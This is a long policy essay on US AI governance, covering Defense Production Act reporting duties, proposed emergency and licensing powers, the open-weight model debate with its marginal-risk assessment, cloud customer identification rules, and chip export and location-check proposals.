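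The reporting duties did not depend on a declared emergency, although a separate part of section 4.2, on foreign customers of cloud companies, relied on a cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015. Critics often argued that no emergency existed. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Rounds may well have been right, but as Bullock and colleagues point out, the president doesn't need an emergency to demand information under the DPA. Rounds's other remark, that AI regulation was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for," is much harder to answer.

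### What Congress made the act for

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, modeling it on powers from the Second World War, so that the government could get the weapons and materials it needed from private industry. Three of the original seven titles survive. Title I lets the president move government contracts to the front of a company's queue and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III pays for new production capacity through loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases. Title VII contains various other provisions, including powers to collect information and block foreign takeovers.

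The act's reach depends on what "national defense" means, and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents have used the act to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, keep natural gas flowing to California and order ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic.

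Much of the DPA's use is routine. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a paper for a Georgetown University research center, reports that the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. Critics who call the DPA an emergency statute are right about its origins and its strongest powers, but procurement officers use the law every working day.

### The case that the order stretched the law

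In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) notes that the act's main powers help the government obtain things that are scarce or that it needs quickly. Mehra argues that AI wasn't scarce, since the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order, and that the government was asking companies for knowledge, not products. Mehra also criticizes President Trump's 2020 use of the act to keep meat-processing plants open.

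The order cited the DPA without naming a section. Lawyers concluded that it relied on section 705, partly because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also said in January 2024 that her department was using the act "to do a survey" of companies training large models.

Section 705, set out in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the president broad power to demand reports from any person, inspect their premises and take their sworn testimony. The president may do this as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

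Mehra reads the end of that sentence as a limit, under which the president can collect information only to help carry out something else in the act, such as prioritizing a contract or funding a factory. On this reading, section 705 gave officials no right to ask about AI if they mainly wanted to learn about it so that they could regulate it later. Mehra supports this with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a procurement law and required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes.

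Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to assume that Congress delegated a decision of great economic or political importance. This part of the argument is weaker, because Mehra concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and has no dollar figure for the order's cost. Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the burden would be small for some of the richest companies in the world.

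The critics have a stronger case when they say that Commerce was turning a survey into continuing regulation. Commerce had mostly used section 705 to study one industry at a time, publish an assessment and move on. Under the rule it proposed in September 2024, a company would tell the department every quarter about large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have to answer them within 30 days and any follow-up questions within seven days. The questions could go beyond the topics in the order. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

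Representative Nancy Mace said at a House hearing, "The new executive powers this EO asserts have no logical sunset" (The Washington Times, 2024). Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said at the same hearing that the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production.

The last part of the objection is that Congress should decide whether AI needs this much oversight. In The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski, of the Americans for Prosperity groups, wrote that Biden was using a "rarely used but very coercive provision" to set up a regulatory scheme without input from Congress. They compared this with his use of the DPA during the 2022 baby formula shortage, and with his student loan forgiveness and workplace vaccine-or-test mandate, both of which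 the Supreme Court struck down. They argued that if such oversight is needed, Congress should pass a law, because an emergency that never ends gives the president lasting power over the economy.

Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, gave the bluntest reply at the hearing, saying the president had to act because "this is not a serious Congress." His description of Congress was hard to dispute, since by the time Mehra wrote, members had introduced more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful. But his legal argument was weak, because Congress's failure to pass one law doesn't expand the power granted by another. It also comes close to the critics' fear that a president would use old emergency laws whenever new ones were hard to pass.

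### The case that section 705 was broad enough

Better defenses of the order start with the text of the Act. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong." Baker suggested using it to collect information about AI research and to forecast breakthroughs, but predicted "challenge and controversy" because many AI companies had never been defense contractors. This opinion carries extra weight because Baker gave it two and a half years before the order was issued.

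Commerce had also set precedents by publishing an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994 and using section 705 in 2018 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military aircraft. The 2018 study devoted more than ten pages to what suppliers paid for physical security and cybersecurity. Bullock and colleagues cite it against the claim that the DPA covers production but not safety, and argue that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as machining a component.

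Some of the history supports the order's critics. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Both sides quote the remark, which has no legal force. Congress seems to have disagreed with Bush, because in 2003 it added a sentence to section 705 that expressly allows studies of the industrial base.

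Commerce addressed the nexus problem in the proposed rule. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI and would soon want to build frontier models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could make such models, whether the models were reliable, how well companies protected them from attack and what an enemy could do with them. The government might then pay for more development or better safeguards.

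That is close to the connection Mehra asks for. Mehra also makes the order seem less related to defense than it was, by attributing aims such as fighting discrimination and labeling AI-generated content to the reporting duties. Those aims appear in the order's general statements of purpose. The tests listed in section 4.2 concern weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-replication.

Mehra concedes that courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra even suggests that a president could use the DPA to make developers train their models to counter cyberattacks, which would be far more intrusive than asking for a report. If both are lawful, the act does reach AI developers, and Biden's mistake was giving the wrong reasons for his order.

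Still, Commerce gave its explanation almost eleven months after the order, whose own explanation was only a phrase about ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI." A skeptical judge might have wondered whether the defense rationale was the real one. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) accepts that earlier surveys were one-off studies and that this one would continue indefinitely. But nothing in the act forbids a continuous survey, and Bullock concludes that critics have a respectable policy argument but a weak legal one, which seems right based on the act's text alone.

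A separate defense is that the duty is mild, but this is only a partial defense because collecting the plans and security arrangements of every leading AI company in one place creates its own risk. Kimbrell and Czerniawski quoted a law professor, John Villasenor, who called the result "a target list" for foreign hackers, and Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Department email the year before. Section 705 makes it a crime for officials to leak confidential information, but that doesn't protect the information from theft.

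### Revocation without a ruling

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to AI companies on January 26, 2024. On the same day, the sister foundation of Americans for Prosperity sued for government records about why the administration had invoked the DPA (Americans for Prosperity, 2024). The complaint didn't ask a judge to strike down the order's reporting duties.

The companies best placed to bring that case had little interest in doing so. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted limits on what Commerce could collect and how it could use the information. According to Bullock, no leading AI company objected to mandatory reporting as such, and they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Most of the people who thought the order illegal didn't have to comply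 with it. Lawsuits over the DPA are also rare outside of foreign takeovers, and Baker found that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction behind the proposed rule and the main reason to sue. No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 allows the government to require ongoing reports from AI developers.

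In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, which relies on cooperation and so avoids the question of how far the Defense Production Act reaches. Defense One (2026) reports that the order encourages companies to give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release and forbids agencies from requiring licenses or advance approval. Officials could learn more from early access to a model than from a quarterly report, but companies are free to refuse.

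### The order and the precedent

The complaints about paperwork, data security and Biden's stated aims were specific to this order, so they mostly stopped mattering when Trump revoked it. The complaint that Congress had no say still applies, because a future president could use section 705 to set up permanent reporting for AI or another industry and cite Biden's order as an example.

In February 2026, after the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways." He thought it would weaken any claim that AI falls outside the act, but would not make every demand lawful. Biden had used the act to ask questions, and Republicans had called even that an overreach. The Pentagon was probably threatening to use Title I, which can compel companies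 to act.

That episode only partly supports the critics' warning. Title I has been law since 1950, and a president could have tried to use it on an AI company even if Biden had never signed the order. Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. They called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thought it unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

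The act's broad wording is therefore a bigger problem than Biden's use of it, and only Congress can change that wording. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* recommends targeted reforms before any renewal. Kimbrell and Czerniawski wanted tighter definitions and a larger role for Congress, and suggested letting the act lapse without those changes. A lapse might not end the reporting power immediately, because section 705 extends it for two years after the act is no longer in effect.

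## Two 2024 blueprints for emergency control and the case for open models

President Biden's order let officials question AI companies but gave them no way to stop a dangerous model. In early 2024, two groups published plans that would have added licenses and emergency powers, but neither became law. The plans set off an argument about open-weight models that has outlasted them because it concerns a problem that no shutdown order can solve.

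### What the plans would have allowed

Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) for the State Department, though a disclaimer says the views are not the government's. The plan drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies and AI labs. Harris, Harris and Beall warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it. They wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards first, because AI was moving so fast that ordinary policymaking "could be overtaken by events." Congress would then create a licensing agency and make developers legally liable for harm.

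The plan's executive summary covers emergency powers in one clause. Congress could define powers to respond to "dangerous and fast-moving AI-related incidents" that might do irreversible harm to national security. The summary doesn't specify who would hold these powers, what they could order, how long an order would last or who would review it. The interim safeguards were arguably more exceptional, because the executive branch would have imposed them before Congress acted.

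The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, set out its proposed emergency powers in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill for members of Congress to adapt. The group's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the bill to the part of Gladstone's plan that needed Congress. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, said in its *Release* (2024) that the government must be ready "to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency."

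In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. The bill would have created an agency led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the main threshold in Biden's order, would at first have faced no restrictions. Developers of "medium-concern" systems would have registered their training plans and tested monthly for new abilities. A system would have counted as "high-concern" if it had an ability that could pose a major security risk or was at or near the frontier. Its developer would have needed separate permits for the hardware, training the system, possessing the weights and deploying it.

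The act also provided two levels of emergency power. The administrator could act alone to halt frontier AI work, but Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, wrote that these powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. The president could declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop frontier AI work, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the act that the administrator thought necessary against "an imminent major security risk." Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would face a felony sentence of 10 to 25 years.

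The one-year limit is tighter in one respect than the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president renew a declaration every year without asking Congress. The group's next draft, described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the emergency powers but based permits on audits by independent private firms.

### How accurate the attack was

Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist who had criticized Biden's order, called the bill's emergency powers "dictatorial" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading," but both of them got parts of the bill wrong.

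Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on the administrator's own authority. That figure was wrong, since Green-Lowe put the limit at two months. But Green-Lowe did not deny that one official could order the shutdown. Green-Lowe also didn't mention that a presidential emergency could last a year, which means that a shutdown involving the president could last longer than Chilson said.

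Chilson also listed weather forecasting among the systems the agency would govern, and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted it. In Mowshowitz's reading, weather forecasting was on a list of uses that qualified for a fast-track application of less than two pages, which is a light requirement but not an exemption.

Chilson exaggerated in writing that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down an agency's new rules. The administrator could skip only the waiting period before a rule took effect, and Congress could still disapprove the rule afterward. However, a rule counted as new under the bill if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. An agency could have used that clause to bring back a rule that Congress had just rejected, and even Mowshowitz, who liked most of the bill, wanted the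 clause removed.

Chilson was right that the bill would have constrained the courts. A judge could have weakened a stricter rule only with "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. A company relying on the first ground would have had to prove that a danger did not exist. Under the bill, a court that found part of the act unconstitutional was to rewrite that part to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz thought this sensible, though rewriting laws is a legislature's work.

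The strongest objection is to the discretion officials would have had over permits. A panel would have scored each application partly on the applicant's "reputation" and willingness to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use these criteria to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep newcomers out. A company could follow every published rule, spend heavily on a model and still not know whether it would be allowed to release it.

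Supporters want discretion because fixed technical rules go out of date and companies learn to game them. In a comment on Mowshowitz (2024), *On the Gladstone Report*, Gladstone similarly explained that the computing thresholds in its full report were only examples, because any specific figure might soon be obsolete. Mowshowitz replied that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

Mowshowitz also asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and whether they would have the president wait for Congress to pass a law. This is a fair argument for some emergency power, but it doesn't justify making that power last a year or include a catch-all clause. A power to suspend one named model for thirty days, with a judge reviewing the evidence, would also address his concern.

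Critics of Gladstone's plan had less text to examine. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected to the plan's recommendation of possible jail terms for unauthorized AI development, but it was mostly about the effective altruism movement's wider influence in Washington, which has little bearing on whether the plan was good. Mowshowitz, who agreed with Gladstone about the danger, made the more useful criticism that the report would not persuade an informed skeptic. Its evidence included informal estimates of a 4 to 20 percent chance of a catastrophe during 2024. None occurred, which doesn't refute a 4 percent estimate, but numbers that nobody can check are a poor basis for powers like these.

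### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Chilson's most specific charge about open models was that the bill would make open-source projects verify and track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe denied that it would force user tracking on all open-source projects, and pointed out that it waived their application fees and required regulators to treat them fairly.

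Green-Lowe's reading was closer to the bill's wording. The bill required permits for high-concern systems, so most open projects would not have needed one. For those that did, knowing customers' real identities was one factor in the score for a permit to hold model weights. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether "customers" included ordinary users. The bill also required officials to weigh the benefits of open development and to make "no automatic determinations" against it.

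But the bill was harsher on the most capable open models than Chilson claimed. The developer of a high-concern model had to show that it could trace the model's use, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down if necessary. A developer can't do these things once strangers have downloaded the weights. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, judged that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria and concluded that under any serious version of the bill such a model "must be illegal, period." Opponents could therefore reasonably read the bill as a ban on these models.

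The difficulty is that a developer can't control copies of an open-weight model. When a company hosts a model, users send requests to its computers and receive answers, so the company can read the requests, close an account, retrain the model to refuse a dangerous task, or switch it off for everyone. An open-weight model is released as a set of files that people can copy, run offline, share, and train further to remove the model's refusals. The copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original download page.

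Ordinary open-source software has a similar problem, but its users generally want the fix. People running a web server, for example, have good reason to patch a security hole. Someone using an open-weight model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models were down worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that no government could have cut off in the same way. R Street puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Within weeks of its release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to remove its safety controls.

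A power to order shutdowns, such as the one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), therefore reaches hosted models but not copied ones. California's SB 1047 faced the same problem in 2024. It would have required developers to build "full shutdown" into their models, which set off a dispute about open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators later limited the duty to models that the developer still controlled, which made compliance possible but excluded downloaded copies.

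Duties to monitor a model after release have the same flaw. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, campaigned against a version of New York's RAISE Act that would have required developers to report unauthorized use of released weights within 72 hours. It called this "infeasible in the open source context," which seems right, because a developer can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before the model is released.

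### What open-model advocates fear losing

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, argued against limits of this kind in March 2024 in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. Thierer (2024) does not discuss either blueprint, but he opposes "arbitrary limitations" on what open systems may do and wants government to target harmful uses and users rather than the underlying model.

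Part of Thierer's case is about who will have access to the technology, and Thierer quotes a founder of the research group fast.ai, who feared that heavy rules would leave frontier AI "inaccessible to everyone who doesn't work at a small number of companies." Under a permit system, an official decides who may study and modify the most powerful models, while open weights let people do so without asking permission. This is why open-source advocates and critics of emergency power often end up on the same side.

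Thierer also argues that the United States can't set AI policy for the world. Meta released Llama 2, then the largest open model from an American company, in July 2023. Less than two months later, an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which had about two and a half times as many parameters. That was weak evidence, since a larger model isn't necessarily better, but the argument looks much stronger now. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Thierer said competed well with leading American models at a fraction of the cost. GLM 5.2 followed in 2026.

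Although the Biden administration worried about frontier models, it took a position close to Thierer's. In a July 2024 report to the president, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) credited open-weight models with a wide range of benefits. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes NTIA's advice that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights." NTIA left room for restrictions later if the evidence changed.

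Thierer's proposal to police uses leaves a gap, which he partly admits when he notes that researchers expect trouble constraining what people do with released models. Punishing misuse works when the police can find the offender afterward and the harm is small enough that the response can wait, which makes it a poor plan for a biological weapon. R Street has since proposed more specific measures, namely federal guidelines, better ways to validate open models and "risk-tiered" liability protection, but these would mostly help honest developers and users.

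### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to make the dispute over open models more testable. They set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, such as search engines, older software and closed models.

One of their examples was attackers who use AI to find flaws in software. Put simply, the steps go like this:

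1. Identify the threat. Criminals run an open model on widely used programs to find flaws that the makers don't know about.
2. Assess the existing risk. Criminals already have automated tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs until something breaks.
3. Assess the existing defenses. Software companies use the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws and send out patches.
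4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The best evidence would compare how many serious flaws attackers find with the open model and without it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can run the same model on their own code and fix the flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The answer depends on defenders keeping pace, and a better model could change it.

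In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk in this case to be low. They judged it higher for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made abuse much easier and the defenses were poor. They also reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most left out some of the steps. They concluded that the research was too limited to show how much risk open models added. Thierer's comment quotes their remark about "significant uncertainty," a more cautious position than his own.

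Those judgments were about 2023 models, and the answer for software flaws has changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could chain several flaws into a working attack by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, to give defenders a head start. R Street reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together.

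R Street concludes that restricting one model doesn't contain a capability. That is reasonable, although the firms already knew which programs Mythos had found flaws in, which may have made their search easier. The result also matters for the second step of the test. If older open models can already do this work, attackers have the capability and nobody can take those releases back, so a new open model adds less to what attackers can do.

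When officials apply the test to one release at a time, they can miss how small increases in risk add up. If each new open model made attackers 10 percent more effective than the one before, ten releases would make them about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). An assessor could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

The test should also use the model as attackers would modify it, because they won't leave the safeguards in place. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology tasks relevant to weapons. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk level.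 In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI released the models partly because of these results. The study is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, but the company was testing its own product.

### Irreversibility and the evidence that would settle it

The strongest reply to the open-model advocates is that the impossibility of controlling open weights after release, which they themselves rely on, is a reason for stricter checks beforehand. If nobody can recall a model, a mistaken release is permanent, whereas a government that mistakenly delays a release can still allow it later, and only the benefits in the meantime are lost. The Center for AI Policy's bill directed officials to consider that an open model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market." Harris and colleagues also cite irreversibility as a reason for a wide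 margin of safety.

The argument for delay holds if three months of testing would reliably reveal a dangerous ability. The delay is then worth it whenever the chance of such an ability, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds three months of lost benefits. Even a small chance could be enough for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that might write better spam.

Advocates of open models have two good answers. One is that rules can also be hard to reverse. The fast.ai founder whom Thierer quotes warned that the effects of regulation "may turn out to be impossible to undo," because a community of independent developers that has dispersed may not come back. Congress can repeal a law, so the comparison isn't exact, but a temporary emergency rule that lasts ten years could do that damage. The other is that a developer abroad may release an equally capable model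 anyway, in which case an American rule would cause delay without preventing the harm.

Rules that apply before release also don't have to ban open models. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats from the data they used to train several models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training. Their other abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and they were small, at 6.9 billion parameters. If the method works on frontier models, a government could require it and still let developers publish their weights.

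The most direct evidence for deciding between openness and stricter rules would come from trials that give comparable groups a safe version of the same dangerous task. One group would use search engines and older open models, and another would also have the new model with its safeguards removed. If the second group did no better, the case for holding the model back would be weak. If it did much better at something with no ready defense, such as making a pathogen, the case for a rule would be strong even if many other uses of the model were harmless.

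A trial can't show whether a national rule would work. To find that out, researchers would need to measure how long a foreign open-weight model takes to match a restricted American one, and what defenders achieve in that time. A six-month delay is nearly worthless unless software companies use it to patch most of the serious flaws. The Mythos episode suggests that the delay can be a matter of weeks for finding software flaws. It provides little evidence about biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

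Someone would still have to run the tests and decide what counts as a failure. The 2024 bill gave that job to an agency with wide discretion, the 2025 draft relied on private auditors, and OpenAI did it for its own models. A narrow rule, published in advance, that specified the dangerous abilities and the pass mark would address much of the objection to discretion, but regulators would have to revise it often to keep up with the models.

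## Monitoring of chips, cloud customers and research

To act on an unreleased AI model, a government must first find out who is training it. Since 2024, officials, lawmakers and campaigners have proposed asking the companies that rent out computing power, checking where the chips are, and keeping track of researchers. Civil-liberties groups object that this monitoring would reach many people who will never train a frontier model, and that the records would later be used for purposes nobody agreed to.

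### Cloud customers

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers identify the people they rent to. The proposal relied on IEEPA and on the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and to log the IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) from which the customer used the account. Providers would have to verify only foreigners' identities. They would keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, so that police could get them. Most of this information would stay with the provider.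 But if a foreigner used the service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to report the customer's details and the training run to the Commerce Department.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital rights group, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the reporting duty would force providers to break the law. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make most cloud companies hand over customer records. The act's emergency exception applies only when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A president's declaration of a national emergency over hacking doesn't meet that test.

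The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised the same conflict and noted that Commerce had not explained how to resolve it. This looks like the best legal objection to the rule. Courts usually prefer a detailed statute to a general grant of power, and officials can already use subpoenas and national security letters to get the records of people they suspect.

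The rule was also vague about which models counted. It covered models with "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious activity, which included spreading disinformation and tricking people into giving up passwords. The Center for Democracy & Technology observed that almost any text generator can do those things. Commerce planned to narrow the definition later by publishing technical conditions, such as a compute threshold. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies and data centers, complained that Commerce meant to publish these conditions without asking for public comment. In the meantime, nobody could tell how many customers the rule would cover.

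The coalition mainly objected that providers can't identify foreign customers without checking everyone. Commerce had said that providers need not verify Americans, but they first have to know who is American. A driver's license doesn't prove that someone is American, because foreign visitors can get one, so cautious companies would probably ask for passports and keep copies in case of an audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried about journalists and dissidents in particular, and wanted companies to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

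The Commerce Department required only a "reasonable belief" about who a customer was, so some companies might have checked less thoroughly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a guarantee that an American billing address or IP address would be enough. That would have met much of the privacy objection, but it would also have let foreign hackers through if they had a stolen American credit card.

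The coalition questioned whether the rule would work. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that identifying customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers, who can use stolen identities or move to providers abroad. Most of the committee's members are telecommunications and technology executives, so its view isn't entirely independent of the industry's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, also doubted that identity checks would deter abuse, and preferred the rule's alternative of exempting providers that have good programs for preventing it.

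The coalition's cost figures are less convincing. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition compared this with the $500 to $4,500 that banks spend on each customer review, but those reviews screen for money laundering, which involves far more than confirming a name.

All this evidence is about hackers, who often need only a cheap server for a few days. Someone training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks and can't easily switch between stolen accounts. Identity checks might therefore work better for AI training than for hacking, the problem they were designed for, but in that case providers need to check only their largest customers.

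The coalition also argued that the rule went beyond IEEPA, which covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest and doesn't let the president regulate the flow of information across borders. The first point is reasonable, since the rule would have required data about Americans dealing with American companies. The second is weak for rented processors but stronger for proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic and which Commerce had expressly included.

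Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but the instruction to identify foreign customers came from a separate order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term.

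### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce has since turned to export controls instead. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

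Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know that it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those countries also count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

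The new rule is much less intrusive than the 2024 proposal. It requires data centers to find out who owns their biggest customers, but not to check customers such as bloggers or students. The procedure was worse, though, because the rule was already in force when the comment period opened. In 2024 the public had three months to object before anything took effect. Comments on the new rule are due by January 19, 2027.

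### Location checks on chips

Export licenses are of little use if buyers smuggle the chips onward. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several methods. Auditors could visit the data center and count the chips, an American company that kept control of the chips could certify that none were missing, or the chips could respond to "pings" from a trusted server. Commerce could also approve other methods.

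A ping limits where a chip can be by timing its reply. The server sends a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, which is closer than mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

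The company or agency running the server would learn which chip had replied, roughly where it was and when it was switched on, but not what it was computing. Most of these chips belong to companies that run data centers, so the chips' locations reveal little about any individual.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, opposes remote controls on hardware in general. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that kill switches and hidden access give hackers a single weak point to attack. Its example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which was meant to encrypt communications while letting the American government hold spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's built-in access made people trust it less.

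The security argument is sound, but Nvidia had other reasons to make it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip it sold in China, and that Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese. A Chinese buyer who thinks Washington can track or disable a chip may buy a Chinese one instead. The statement is also about switching chips off, which the pings would not do, and it does not mention the Chip Security Act.

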